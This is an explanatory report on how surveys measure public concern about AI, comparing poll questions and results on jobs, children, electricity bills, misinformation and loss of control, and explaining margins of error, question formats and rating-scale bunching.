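# Measuring Which AI Harms the Public Means When It Reports Concern

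## What a survey question about concern measures

The review *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions about artificial intelligence (AI) from 218 studies, the earliest from 2014. People who use such surveys often cite a single number, the share of the public that is concerned. One source for this number in the United States is a tracking question from Pew Research Center. In the newest results, from June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026), up from 37% in November 2021.

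The question is "Overall, would you say the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life ...", and respondents complete it with one of three answers.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
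| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The change in question wording is unlikely to have caused it, because the figure hardly moved when Pew Research Center dropped the 2021 version's short definition of AI and its reference to "computer programs". The total has been flat since 2023, except among young adults. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of people under 30 who are more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

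Other pollsters find the same lean. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality US surveys that asked different questions, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. In Quinnipiac University's survey, for example, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse.

The tracking question does not mention any specific harm. A respondent who picks "more concerned" may be thinking of job loss, if employers use AI for work they now pay people to do. Another may be thinking of harm to children, including chatbots that give a child dangerous advice and sexual images that people make with AI. Others may worry about their electricity bills, which could rise if the data centres that run AI use so much power that utilities pass the cost on to households. Respondents may also have in mind misinformation,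 meaning false text, pictures and video that AI makes cheap to produce and hard to recognise, or loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. Each of these harms would need its own law and probably its own agency, and a legislator who knows only the 52% figure cannot tell which to address first.

### Four steps to an answer

Psychologists who study surveys divide answering into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant thoughts, forming a judgement, and fitting that judgement to the options on offer. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, call this the most widely accepted model in public opinion research. Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, in *Background Papers*, illustrated an early version with a factual question, whether the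 respondent saw a doctor in the past two weeks. Respondents may take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before, remember two similar visits as one, misjudge how long ago a visit was, or leave one out from embarrassment. A researcher could in principle catch such mistakes by checking the clinic's records, but there are no comparable records of concern.

A 40-year-old payroll clerk and a retired teacher could both tell Pew's interviewers that they are more concerned than excited about AI, yet differ at every step in reaching that answer.

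Respondents may understand a question about "AI" differently. A clerk might think of the software her employer is trying out, and a teacher of the chatbot that writes her grandson's essays. When a subject is unfamiliar, respondents also infer its meaning from the questions just before it. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe an experiment with the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. After questions on inflation, 27.5% of respondents favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions, probably because people took it for an anti-inflation measure. Similarly, questions about layoffs could lead respondents to read a later question about "AI" as one about jobs.

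At the recall step, people retrieve only some of their beliefs. Tourangeau and Rasinski compare this to drawing a sample that over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily, which depends on things like how recently and how often a person has thought of it. The first thought may not be the one that matters most to them. If the clerk's firm announced cuts last week, she will think of cuts. The teacher, who has just read about a fake video, will think of that, though at a calmer moment she might say that her grandson's schooling troubles her more.

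Respondents then turn their thoughts into a judgement. In one account, which Tourangeau and Rasinski take from the psychologist Norman Anderson, people place each thought on a scale, give it a weight and combine the results, for instance by adding them. In this example, negative numbers stand for worry and positive numbers for excitement. The clerk has one grave fear, at −6, and one real hope, say for new medicines, at +3. The teacher has three mild irritations at −1 each and almost no hopes. Both totals are −3, so a pollster gets the same answer from both women, although the clerk is frightened and the teacher is annoyed.

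Fitting the judgement to the answer options loses further information. Pew's three answers record the balance between concern and excitement but not the strength of either. Someone with terrible fears and equally great hopes belongs under "equally concerned and excited", while someone with faint unease and no hopes belongs under "more concerned than excited". The concerned share can therefore grow because people lose enthusiasm, even if nobody worries more. The excited share halved between 2021 and 2026, from 18% to 9%, but the trend alone cannot show how much of the change comes from new fear and how much from lost hope.

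The middle answer probably also attracts people who have no opinion. The tracking question has no "not sure" option, and only 1% leave it blank. In the same survey, Pew Research Center offered "not sure" on a question about whether AI will mean more or fewer jobs, and 14% chose it. Eileen Yam, who directs the Center's research on science and society, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI is not front of mind for most people, and that a third of adults said they were not sure whether it would benefit or harm them personally. She compared them to undecided voters.

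The four steps are best treated as a list of places where answers can go wrong, since people do not always take them in order or carefully. Some choose a reply before the interviewer has finished reading the question. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still found the model productive after thirty years, but thought it needed to be supplemented with research on motivation, especially on respondents who settle for an answer that is good enough.

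### Five meanings of "concern"

Even if every respondent had the same harm in mind, "concerned" would still be ambiguous. Here it means only how worried people say they are about something. Readers of polls take it to mean at least five things, and surveys that measure them separately produce quite different numbers.

A person can expect a harm without worrying about it. In June 2026, 71% of the adults in Pew Research Center's sample thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Only 52% were more concerned than excited, so at least 19% expected fewer jobs but were not more concerned than excited. Perhaps they think the losses will be small, fall on others, or come with benefits that make up for them.

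Fewer people fear a harm for themselves than expect it to happen. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports two of the center's surveys, which together asked about both. In June and July, 58% of US adults expected AI to have a negative impact on employment over ten years. In February and March, 29% were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI, while 41% were not and 30% did not work. Among those who worked, about four in ten were worried.

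People usually fear more for society than for themselves. In an April 2026 Fox News poll reported by Balara (2026), 56% of voters thought AI hurts job creation in the country, 38% thought it hurts people's daily lives, and 30% thought it hurts their own. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 40% of adults in another survey expected a negative impact on society and 31% expected one on their own lives. People can consistently hold both views. A retired teacher, for example, has no job to lose but may worry a good deal about her former pupils.

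Priority, which pollsters also call salience, is how highly a respondent ranks a harm relative to other issues. None of the questions so far measures it, because respondents never have to weigh AI against anything else. A respondent can report being very concerned about AI, rents, crime and the climate, and still base their vote on rents.

Wanting government to regulate AI is also different from expecting AI to do harm. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 68% said that government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 39% expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative. So at least 28% of adults wanted more regulation of AI without expecting its overall impact to be negative. Democrats and Republicans were only five points apart in expecting a negative impact (41% and 36%) but 22 points apart in thinking government had done too little (80% and 58%).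 What people want from government evidently depends on their view of government as well as their view of AI. The answer "too little" also doesn't show whether people would regulate chatbots for children or power stations first.

### Answers, samples and margins

All the questions above are closed questions, in which respondents pick from answers the pollster wrote. In an open-ended question, they reply in their own words and researchers sort the replies into categories. The format can change a result a great deal. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from the 2008 presidential election, when pollsters asked voters in both formats which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When voters heard a list of five issues that included the economy, 58% chose it, compared with 35% who named it without a list. Only 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer that was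 not on it, while 43% of those who did not hear the list gave such an answer.

A list of harms does part of the recall step for respondents. It reminds them of things they care about but had not thought of at that moment, and steers them away from anything the pollster left out. So an open-ended question will tend to undercount a harm that many people would recognise on a list, and a closed question will tend to overcount the harms it lists. Neither format gives the true figure for worries about AI.

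A survey's accuracy also depends on how its respondents are recruited. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, for example, recruits its panel by writing to randomly selected home addresses. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who sign up through advertisements or websites that offer rewards. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online samples from 2021 with 28 facts known from government data, such as how many people smoke. The three probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the three opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points.

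Much of that error seems to come from people who click "yes" to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. In a poll on AI, such respondents would appear worried about every harm on the list. Probability panels also have a weakness, because the pollster knows the chance of selecting an address but not the chance that the person living there will agree to join. Those who join are more active in public life than average, and all three panels in the test overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points.

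A random sample also allows a pollster to calculate a margin of error. A margin of ±3 points at the usual 95% confidence level means that if the pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would be within 3 points of the figure for the whole population. A simple random sample needs 1,067 people to have that margin, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. A subgroup of 160 people has a margin of ±8, so findings about groups such as young Republicans deserve caution. Weighting, which adjusts for groups who answer less often, widens the margin further. The calculation has no basis for opt-in panels, and *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) reminded members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research that the association regards a margin of sampling error for such panels as misleading.

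The difference between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) had a margin of ±1.6 points, and the June 2026 survey had a margin of ±1.8. The margin for the difference between them is √(1.6² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.4 points, so the rise in concern from 50% to 52% could be chance, but the 15-point rise since 2021 is too large to be. These margins cover only the chance involved in choosing respondents, so the June 2026 margin would still be ±1.8 if half the respondents took "AI" to mean chatbots and the other half took it to mean robots.

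## What polls find on jobs, children, bills, misinformation and loss of control

Naming a harm in a poll question partly clarifies what respondents take "AI" to mean. Someone asked about AI and jobs knows the question isn't about armed robots, but "jobs" could still mean the national labour market, their own job or their child's first job, and pollsters get very different figures for each. Polls on children, bills, misinformation and loss of control have the same problem.

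### Jobs

The highest figures come from questions about the whole country. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 71% expected AI to mean fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, 5% expected more and 10% expected little difference. The share expecting fewer jobs was up from 64% in 2024. It rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, and they are now about as pessimistic as people aged 30 to 64.

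Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives almost the same figure. In its March telephone survey of 1,397 adults, 70% thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, also in March, 59% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates within five years, and 7% expected the reverse. The five-year limit probably explains part of the gap, although Fox News also polled only registered voters.

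People who expect AI to reduce jobs may fear different consequences. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,000 UK adults. In it, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created and cause widespread unemployment, and 22% thought job losses would happen fast enough to cause civil unrest. On who would benefit, 65% expected the economic gains to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. These were separate questions, so the groups overlap. Someone who fears unemployment may want retraining, while someone who objects to who gets the money may care more about taxes.

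Questions about a person's own job produce much lower figures, and the result depends heavily on whether the pollster counts people who are not working. The 29% of adults and the four in ten workers who feared for their jobs or hours come from one question, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center put to 1,330 people in February and March 2026. It asked how worried they were that they could "lose your job or see your hours reduced due to artificial intelligence". Of all adults, 10% were very worried, 18% somewhat worried, 21% not too worried and 19% not at all worried, while 30% were not working. The rounded figures add up to 28% worried, and the share among people in work is 28 ÷ (10 + 18 + 21 + 19), or about 41%.

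Both percentages are correct. The lower one is the share of the whole population that is worried, and the higher one is the share of workers. Comparing age groups by the lower one is misleading, because most people aged 65 and over had no job to lose. In that group, 8% were worried, against 44% of those aged 30 to 49, a gap of 36 points. Among those with a job, the shares were about 31% and 48%, a gap of about 17 points. The second gap is uncertain, because only about 75 of the older respondents were working, and their margin of error is more than ±10 points.

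Other pollsters asked only people with jobs. Quinnipiac University's March poll found that 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Fox News found that 31% of employed voters were worried about losing their job in the next five years. These figures are about ten points below Annenberg's 41%, perhaps because Annenberg included shorter hours, which workers may think much more likely than losing their job.

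Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, asked about the shortest period, the next two years. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that argues for more regulation of AI, and they surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. They found that 27% of voters were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job in that time, 24% were a little worried, 47% were not worried at all, and 2% said AI had already taken it. An advocate could report that about a quarter of voters are worried, or about half if "a little worried" is counted.

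| Poll | Respondents | Harm in the question | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | All US adults | Losing one's job or some hours | 28% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, same survey | US adults in work | Losing one's job or some hours | About 41% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | US adults in work | One's job becoming obsolete | 30% |
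| Fox News, March 2026 | US voters in work | Losing one's job within five years | 31% |
| Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | US voters | AI taking one's job within two years | 27% |
| King’s College London, April 2026 | UK workers | AI replacing one's job | 38% |

The polls also differ on who is worried. In the UK survey, 45% of graduate workers were worried about their own jobs, compared with 34% of non-graduates. In the American survey by Toscano and Stone, college graduates were much less worried than other voters. The two countries may really differ, or the two-year limit may have led graduates who expect to lose their jobs later to report less worry.

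Young people's job prospects are a separate worry. In the King's College London survey, 56% of the public agreed with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years because of AI. In a companion sample of 1,000 university students, 60% expected AI to make the job market much tougher by the time they graduated, and 30% would now choose a different subject. Toscano and Stone found that 38% of American parents registered to vote feared that AI would hurt their children's job prospects. Retired people can feel this worry strongly and still answer "not working" to Annenberg's question.

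### Children

General polls about AI often leave children out. The April Fox News poll that Balara reported asked whether AI helps or hurts privacy, job creation, the national economy, competitiveness with other countries, people's daily lives and the respondent's own life. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about seven areas, including utility bills and the creative arts, but not children. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported shared concern about AI's effect on the youngest generation, but the March 2026 announcement has a result on education and none on that generation. A legislator who lists public worries from such polls may leave out children because the pollsters did not ask about them.

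When the Annenberg Public Policy Center added "children's safety online" to its list in June and July 2026, 61% of its 1,320 respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on it over the next ten years and 11% expected a positive one. The phrase is broad enough that one parent might think of companion chatbots, which companies market as friends, another of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images or videos) of real children, and a third of adults who use AI to pose as teenagers. Worry about companion chatbots might lead to rules for the companies that make them, while sexual deepfakes are largely a matter for criminal law and the websites that host them. The phrase also leaves out anything that happens offline, such as a child letting a chatbot do her homework.

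Toscano and Stone asked voters about the statement "AI chatbots can be good friends and companions for children". 48% called it mostly or totally false, 8% called it mostly or totally true, 26% were unsure, and 19% were not familiar with AI companions. In a separate question, 63% opposed children having AI friends, including 23% who would allow exceptions. Another 30% found AI companions acceptable if they did not replace human friends, and 7% saw them as a solution to loneliness. These answers add up to 100%, so people unfamiliar with AI companions apparently had to take a position too, and some of the 63% may have been reacting to the idea for the first time.

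Voters in the same survey judged some chatbot harms to young people more severely than others. Toscano and Stone asked when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. 70% of voters chose a case where a chatbot convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide, but only 43% chose one where it gives a student incorrect study help. The institute has campaigned on this subject, but that can hardly explain a 27-point gap between two items in the same list.

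The share of people who seem worried about AI's effect on learning depends partly on the answers a poll offers. In March, 64% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025. In the summer, 40% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would have a negative impact on education and skill development. Another 25% chose an option Annenberg offered, that the positive and negative effects would be equal. Many of them would probably have had to choose between more harm and more good in Quinnipiac's poll. Neither question separates worries about cheating from worries that students will stop learning to think, though schools would handle the two problems quite differently.

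In a King's College London survey, 60% of the public believed AI had harmed other people's ability to think, and 27% believed it had harmed their own. Among university students, 46% of women thought AI was worsening their ability to think for themselves, while 41% of men thought it was improving theirs. The respondents were adults judging themselves and other adults, so these figures are weak evidence about young children.

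Parents may not know what their children do with AI chatbots. For a February 2026 report, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 parents of 13- to 17-year-olds, with a margin of error of ±3.3 points, and asked whether the teenager ever used AI chatbots "as far as you know". CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that 54% of the teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork and about one in ten had got emotional support from one, while many parents were unaware of their child's use. A mother who believes that her son does not use chatbots has no particular reason to worry about what they tell him, but her answer might change if she found out that he does.

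### Bills

Poll questions about bills usually mention data centres, leaving respondents to make the link to AI themselves. In July 2026, AP-NORC (a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC) and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute interviewed 3,424 US adults. Labow (2026) reports in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% in 2025. The pollsters also asked how concerned people were about data centres' possible effects on electricity prices, water supplies and power cuts.

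*Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that a majority were extremely or very concerned about the impact on electricity prices or the water supply. Labow reports that most adults were at least somewhat concerned about blackouts. Because "at least somewhat" is a lower bar, these two results don't show whether people worry about blackouts as much as about prices.

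The question was about prices and water in the communities where companies build data centres. A respondent who lives far from any data centre can be very concerned for those communities without worrying about her own household. Mary Fisher, a 68-year-old from Jacksonville, Florida, told the Associated Press that she hadn't seen any data centres in her neighbourhood and that the issue hadn't come up for her. Water is an especially local problem. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, called data centres' water use "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". Higher electricity prices, however, can affect people who live far from any data centre.

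The pollsters combined NORC's randomly recruited panel with volunteers from opt-in panels and used a statistical model to correct for the volunteers' likely bias. The accuracy of the ±2.2-point margin of error depends on how well that correction works.

*Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports results from a purely probability-based panel. In July and August, 50% of 10,548 US adults said data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January, when Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults. A 12-point rise between samples of that size is far too large to be chance. Over the same months, the share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose even more, from 30% to 49%. People seem to be turning against data centres in general, so the rise in the energy figure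 may not all come from people who have looked at their bills.

Fewer people link AI to higher household bills when the question doesn't mention data centres. In February and March, 38% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would have a negative impact on household utility costs "such as electricity or water", and 26% were not sure. Among adults under 30, 53% expected a negative impact, while 35% of people aged 65 and over were not sure. On jobs, only 7% of adults were not sure in the summer survey. Respondents need to know that AI could affect their bills before they can give an opinion on it.

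Respondents can also be mistaken about why their bills have gone up. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* describes the evidence that data centres are raising power prices as mixed, since prices also reflect repairs to old equipment and extreme weather. Opposition to a data centre is not a reliable sign of worry about bills either. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town*, a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people, 59% would think about higher energy or water prices if a company proposed a data centre in their community, and 44% about job losses from AI or automation.

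### Misinformation

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 51% of adults expected AI to harm the accuracy of news and information online, and 12% expected it to help. That wording covers fake videos and articles, but respondents probably weren't thinking of fraudsters using AI to steal people's savings or chatbots inventing sources.

People may fear that a fake will fool them or that it will fool others. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 56% of adults were confident they could tell an authentic video from one made with AI, and 42% were not. Yet 28% said they had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated. The true share must be higher, because people who never found out could not report it. Someone confident of spotting fakes may still worry a great deal that they will influence other people's votes, which the confidence question does not measure.

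Quinnipiac asked what the federal government should do about AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements. It found that 38% favored a ban, 45% favored requiring advertisers to disclose the use of AI, and 11% favored no regulation. This is evidence of support for rules, but only indirect evidence of worry. The question also covered only advertisements, whose sponsors a regulator can fine. Most of these rules would not reach an anonymous account that posts a fake recording of a candidate the night before an election.

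Wrong answers from chatbots are a separate problem from deliberate deception. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 53% agreed that they had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive. Only 18% believed that a well-written prompt would always get the truth. In the King's College London sample of university students, 37% had come across factual errors in AI-generated content and 31% had come across made-up sources, quotes or statistics.

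Such experience doesn't necessarily worry people. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 76% thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, while 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about. Some of these users presumably check what they read, or ask only about things that don't matter much. Wariness can even make people less concerned for themselves, because they don't expect to fall for a false answer. Eom and colleagues also asked about the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and music. About 40% called it very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% said so for themselves.

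Scams fit poorly under "misinformation", although they are the kind of deception most likely to cost a person money. A father who fears that criminals will copy his daughter's voice and ring him for cash might class that worry as misinformation, privacy or crime. Polls on privacy may pick up some of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly seven in ten of 5,119 US adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to become more secure. Some of the seven in ten were presumably thinking of fraud, but others may have been thinking of employers, advertisers or the police.

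### Loss of control

Two questions in the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) show how much the label can mislead. After a period of news about rogue AI agents, 38% of US adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Newspapers could fairly report that 73% of Americans are concerned about extinction. But when asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion.

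A threat to survival can come from AI that nobody controls or from people who use AI to do harm, such as terrorists who design a weapon with it. The survival question does not separate the two, so it reveals little about concern over loss of control. While 33% of adults were more worried about autonomous agents than about human misuse, 27% were not concerned about survival or gave no answer. The share who were both concerned about survival and more worried about autonomous agents could therefore be anywhere from 6%, if all of the 27% picked autonomous agents, to 33%, if none of them did. Quinnipiac could calculate the exact share by tabulating one question against the other.

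Asking people to choose between human misuse and rogue agents also has limits, because it measures which threat concerns them more but not how much either concerns them. About 85% picked one of the two, though only 73% were concerned about survival, so at least 12% of adults picked a threat without being concerned that AI could threaten human survival. People who chose human misuse may also be very worried about rogue agents. When Toscano and Stone asked separately about penalties for AI companies in different cases, 70% of voters wanted major fines or penalties if AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% wanted them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant.

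What people imagine when they hear "autonomous AI" also affects their concern about loss of control. Gottfried and colleagues asked people in February which technology came to mind first when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, including the film *The Terminator*. Someone who pictures a chatbot may struggle to see how it could escape anyone's control. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 42% agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, 33% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. People who believe that AI only follows instructions ought to see human misuse as the main danger. The survey was in October 2025, before much of the news about agents acting on their own, and opinion may have changed since.

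Respondents also use "control" when talking about decisions that people choose to hand over to AI. In the March Fox News poll, nearly two-thirds of voters were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons, and 93% said that a human should have to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people. Safety researchers would not call it loss of control if a weapon picked its own targets as its commanders intended. Addressing that concern requires a rule about what armies may delegate, whereas stopping AI systems from resisting correction is largely a technical problem.

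General worry about AI may account for part of the 73%. In March, when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults about AI without mentioning a harm, 80% said they were concerned and 38% were very concerned. In September, 38% were also very concerned about human survival. The two surveys had different samples and the match may be a coincidence, but it is also consistent with many people answering the survival question based on their overall feeling about AI.

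For each of the five harms, the table lists the main worries respondents may have in mind and one typical question, shortened.

| Harm | Worries under the label | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Fewer jobs in the country; losing one's own job or hours; fewer first jobs for young people; gains that go mainly to investors | Pew Research Center: will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? |
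| Children | Companion chatbots; chatbots that encourage self-harm; sexual deepfakes; cheating and weaker thinking | Annenberg Public Policy Center: what impact will AI have on children's safety online? |
| Bills | Higher household bills; blackouts; water shortages near data centres | Kennedy: are data centres mostly good or mostly bad for home energy costs? |
| Misinformation | Fake videos and news; wrong answers from chatbots; scams; deception in elections | Annenberg Public Policy Center: what impact will AI have on the accuracy of news and information online? |
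| Loss of control | AI systems that act against human intentions; people who use AI to do harm; weapons that choose their own targets | Quinnipiac University Poll: how concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? |

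## Rating many harms on the same scale

Most of the figures on jobs, children, bills, misinformation and loss of control come from separate polls with different questions and answer options, so readers can't compare them to see which harm worries people most. The most common solution is to ask the same people to rate each harm on a list using a single scale, for example from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned".

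In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking (Travis M., *Study Report*) had 403 people in the United States rate 16 possible AI harms, one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation had the highest average, at about 3.2, followed by scams and manipulation at 3.1. Authoritarian control, in which governments or other powerful bodies use AI to watch and suppress people, came third at just over 3.0, and job losses came fourth at 2.8.

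The nine harms ranked fourth to twelfth all have averages between 2.5 and 2.8, a range of less than a tenth of the scale. They include job losses, autonomous weapons, inequality and people passing off AI work as their own. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as is common on five-point scales, the margin of error on the difference between two of these averages is roughly ±0.12. The gap between job losses at 2.80 and concentration of power at 2.74 is within that margin, and Travis M. warns against reading much into the order of neighbouring harms. The suffering of AI systems themselves is the only item with an average below 2.

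The order also depends on how Clearer Thinking drew up its list. Of the two items related to loss of control, ceding more and more decisions to AI ranked seventh and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) ranked thirteenth. The list did not include electricity bills or children's safety. The participants were volunteers from Clearer Thinking's own recruitment platform, and 74% reported at least moderate knowledge of AI, so the averages may not hold for the whole public.

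About half of the participants also read a longer description of each harm, with examples such as scammers who clone a child's voice. Their ratings were 0.14 points higher on average. With about 200 people in each group, chance can produce gaps of up to about 0.17, so it could explain this difference, and the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

### Why ratings bunch

Respondents rate each harm separately, so they can call every one very serious, and a tired respondent can tick the same column all the way down. Anyone who rates 16 harms on a five-point scale must also give the same score to at least four of them. Pollsters tend to list harms that many people already worry about, which leaves few that would score low. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 56% of US adults were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs and 57% about the loss of human connection,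 two harms with little in common.

Bunching matters most when the ratings are about what government should do. In September 2026, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and eight in ten thought the same about protecting workers. Respondents were counted as wanting a goal prioritised if they rated it extremely or very important, so they did not have to choose between the two.

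If exactly 80% of respondents gave each goal a high rating, at least 60% gave both a high rating, because 80 + 80 − 100 = 60. If Congress had time for only one bill, all of these people might put workers first, or all might put human control first, and the poll results would be the same. Publishing the "extremely" answers separately would show more about how strongly people feel, but not which goal a respondent who ticks "extremely" twice would put first. MaxDiff, which shows people short lists and asks them to pick the most and least important item in each, avoids this problem because respondents cannot tie two items for most important.

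In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about the poll, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*. On a rating scale, someone like him could mark both worries as extremely important, and the pollster would not learn which one worried him more.

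Ratings can still distinguish goals with very different levels of support. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of adults rated promoting innovation highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. A gap of about 30 points is far too large to be due to chance, so a legislator can conclude that these goals have narrower support.

Experts' ratings have the same weakness. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, compares severity ratings for 24 risks with each expert's choice of the three most concerning. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but 8th among the top-three choices. The comparison is imperfect because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose their top three from the whole list.

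### General worry

In the Clearer Thinking data, people who were more concerned about one harm tended to be more concerned about all the others. Every pair of the 16 harms had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.48 on a scale where 0 means that two ratings are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers, and found that one dimension accounted for about 50% of the variance in the ratings. That dimension is general worry, an overall attitude to AI that raises or lowers a person's ratings of all the harms together.

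The second finding follows almost entirely from the first. Suppose that a survey has *k* ratings, that each has a variance of 1, and that every pair correlates at *r*. The total variance is then *k*. Now add up each person's ratings and divide by √*k*, which gives a single score for general worry. The variance of the sum is *k*, from the ratings themselves, plus *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, from the pairs. Dividing by *k* gives 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* as the variance of the score, so its share of the total is

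(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

With 16 ratings and a correlation of 0.4, the largest dimension accounts for (1 + 15 × 0.4) / 16 = 7/16, or 44%, of the variation. With the 0.48 that Travis M. found, it accounts for 51%, very close to the reported 50%. Each of the other 15 dimensions would account for only (1 − 0.48) / 16, or about 3%, so one dimension will look much larger than the rest in any chart of such data. The remaining half or so of the variation comes from worries about particular harms and from random error.

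General worry may reflect real alarm about AI, but people who are anxious about most things, or who favour the top of any scale, would produce the same pattern. All 16 items described something bad, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Before they saw the list, participants also rated their concern about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. For their own lives, 35% chose one of the two highest answers, compared with 55% for society. Other polls show the same gap, but Travis M. also compared each person's two answers and found that 43% were more concerned for society and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. The average gap was about a tenth of the scale, which is more than the difference in ratings between the fourth and twelfth harms on the list.

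### Subtracting each person's average

A researcher can remove general worry by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. The result is relative worry, or how much more a harm troubles someone than the other harms on the list do. In this invented example, three people rate five harms from 0 to 4, with relative worry in brackets.

| Respondent | Jobs | Children | Bills | Misinformation | Loss of control | Own average |
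|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | 4 (+1) | 2 (−1) | 3 (0) | 3 (0) | 3 (0) | 3 |
| Retired teacher | 0 (−1) | 2 (+1) | 1 (0) | 2 (+1) | 0 (−1) | 1 |
| Clerk's colleague | 2 (+1) | 0 (−1) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 |

On the raw ratings, the clerk worries about children as much as the teacher does, and more about misinformation. The relative figures show that those two harms are the teacher's main worries, while the clerk's is jobs. But the relative figures are identical for the clerk and her colleague, although she is extremely concerned about jobs and he is only somewhat concerned.

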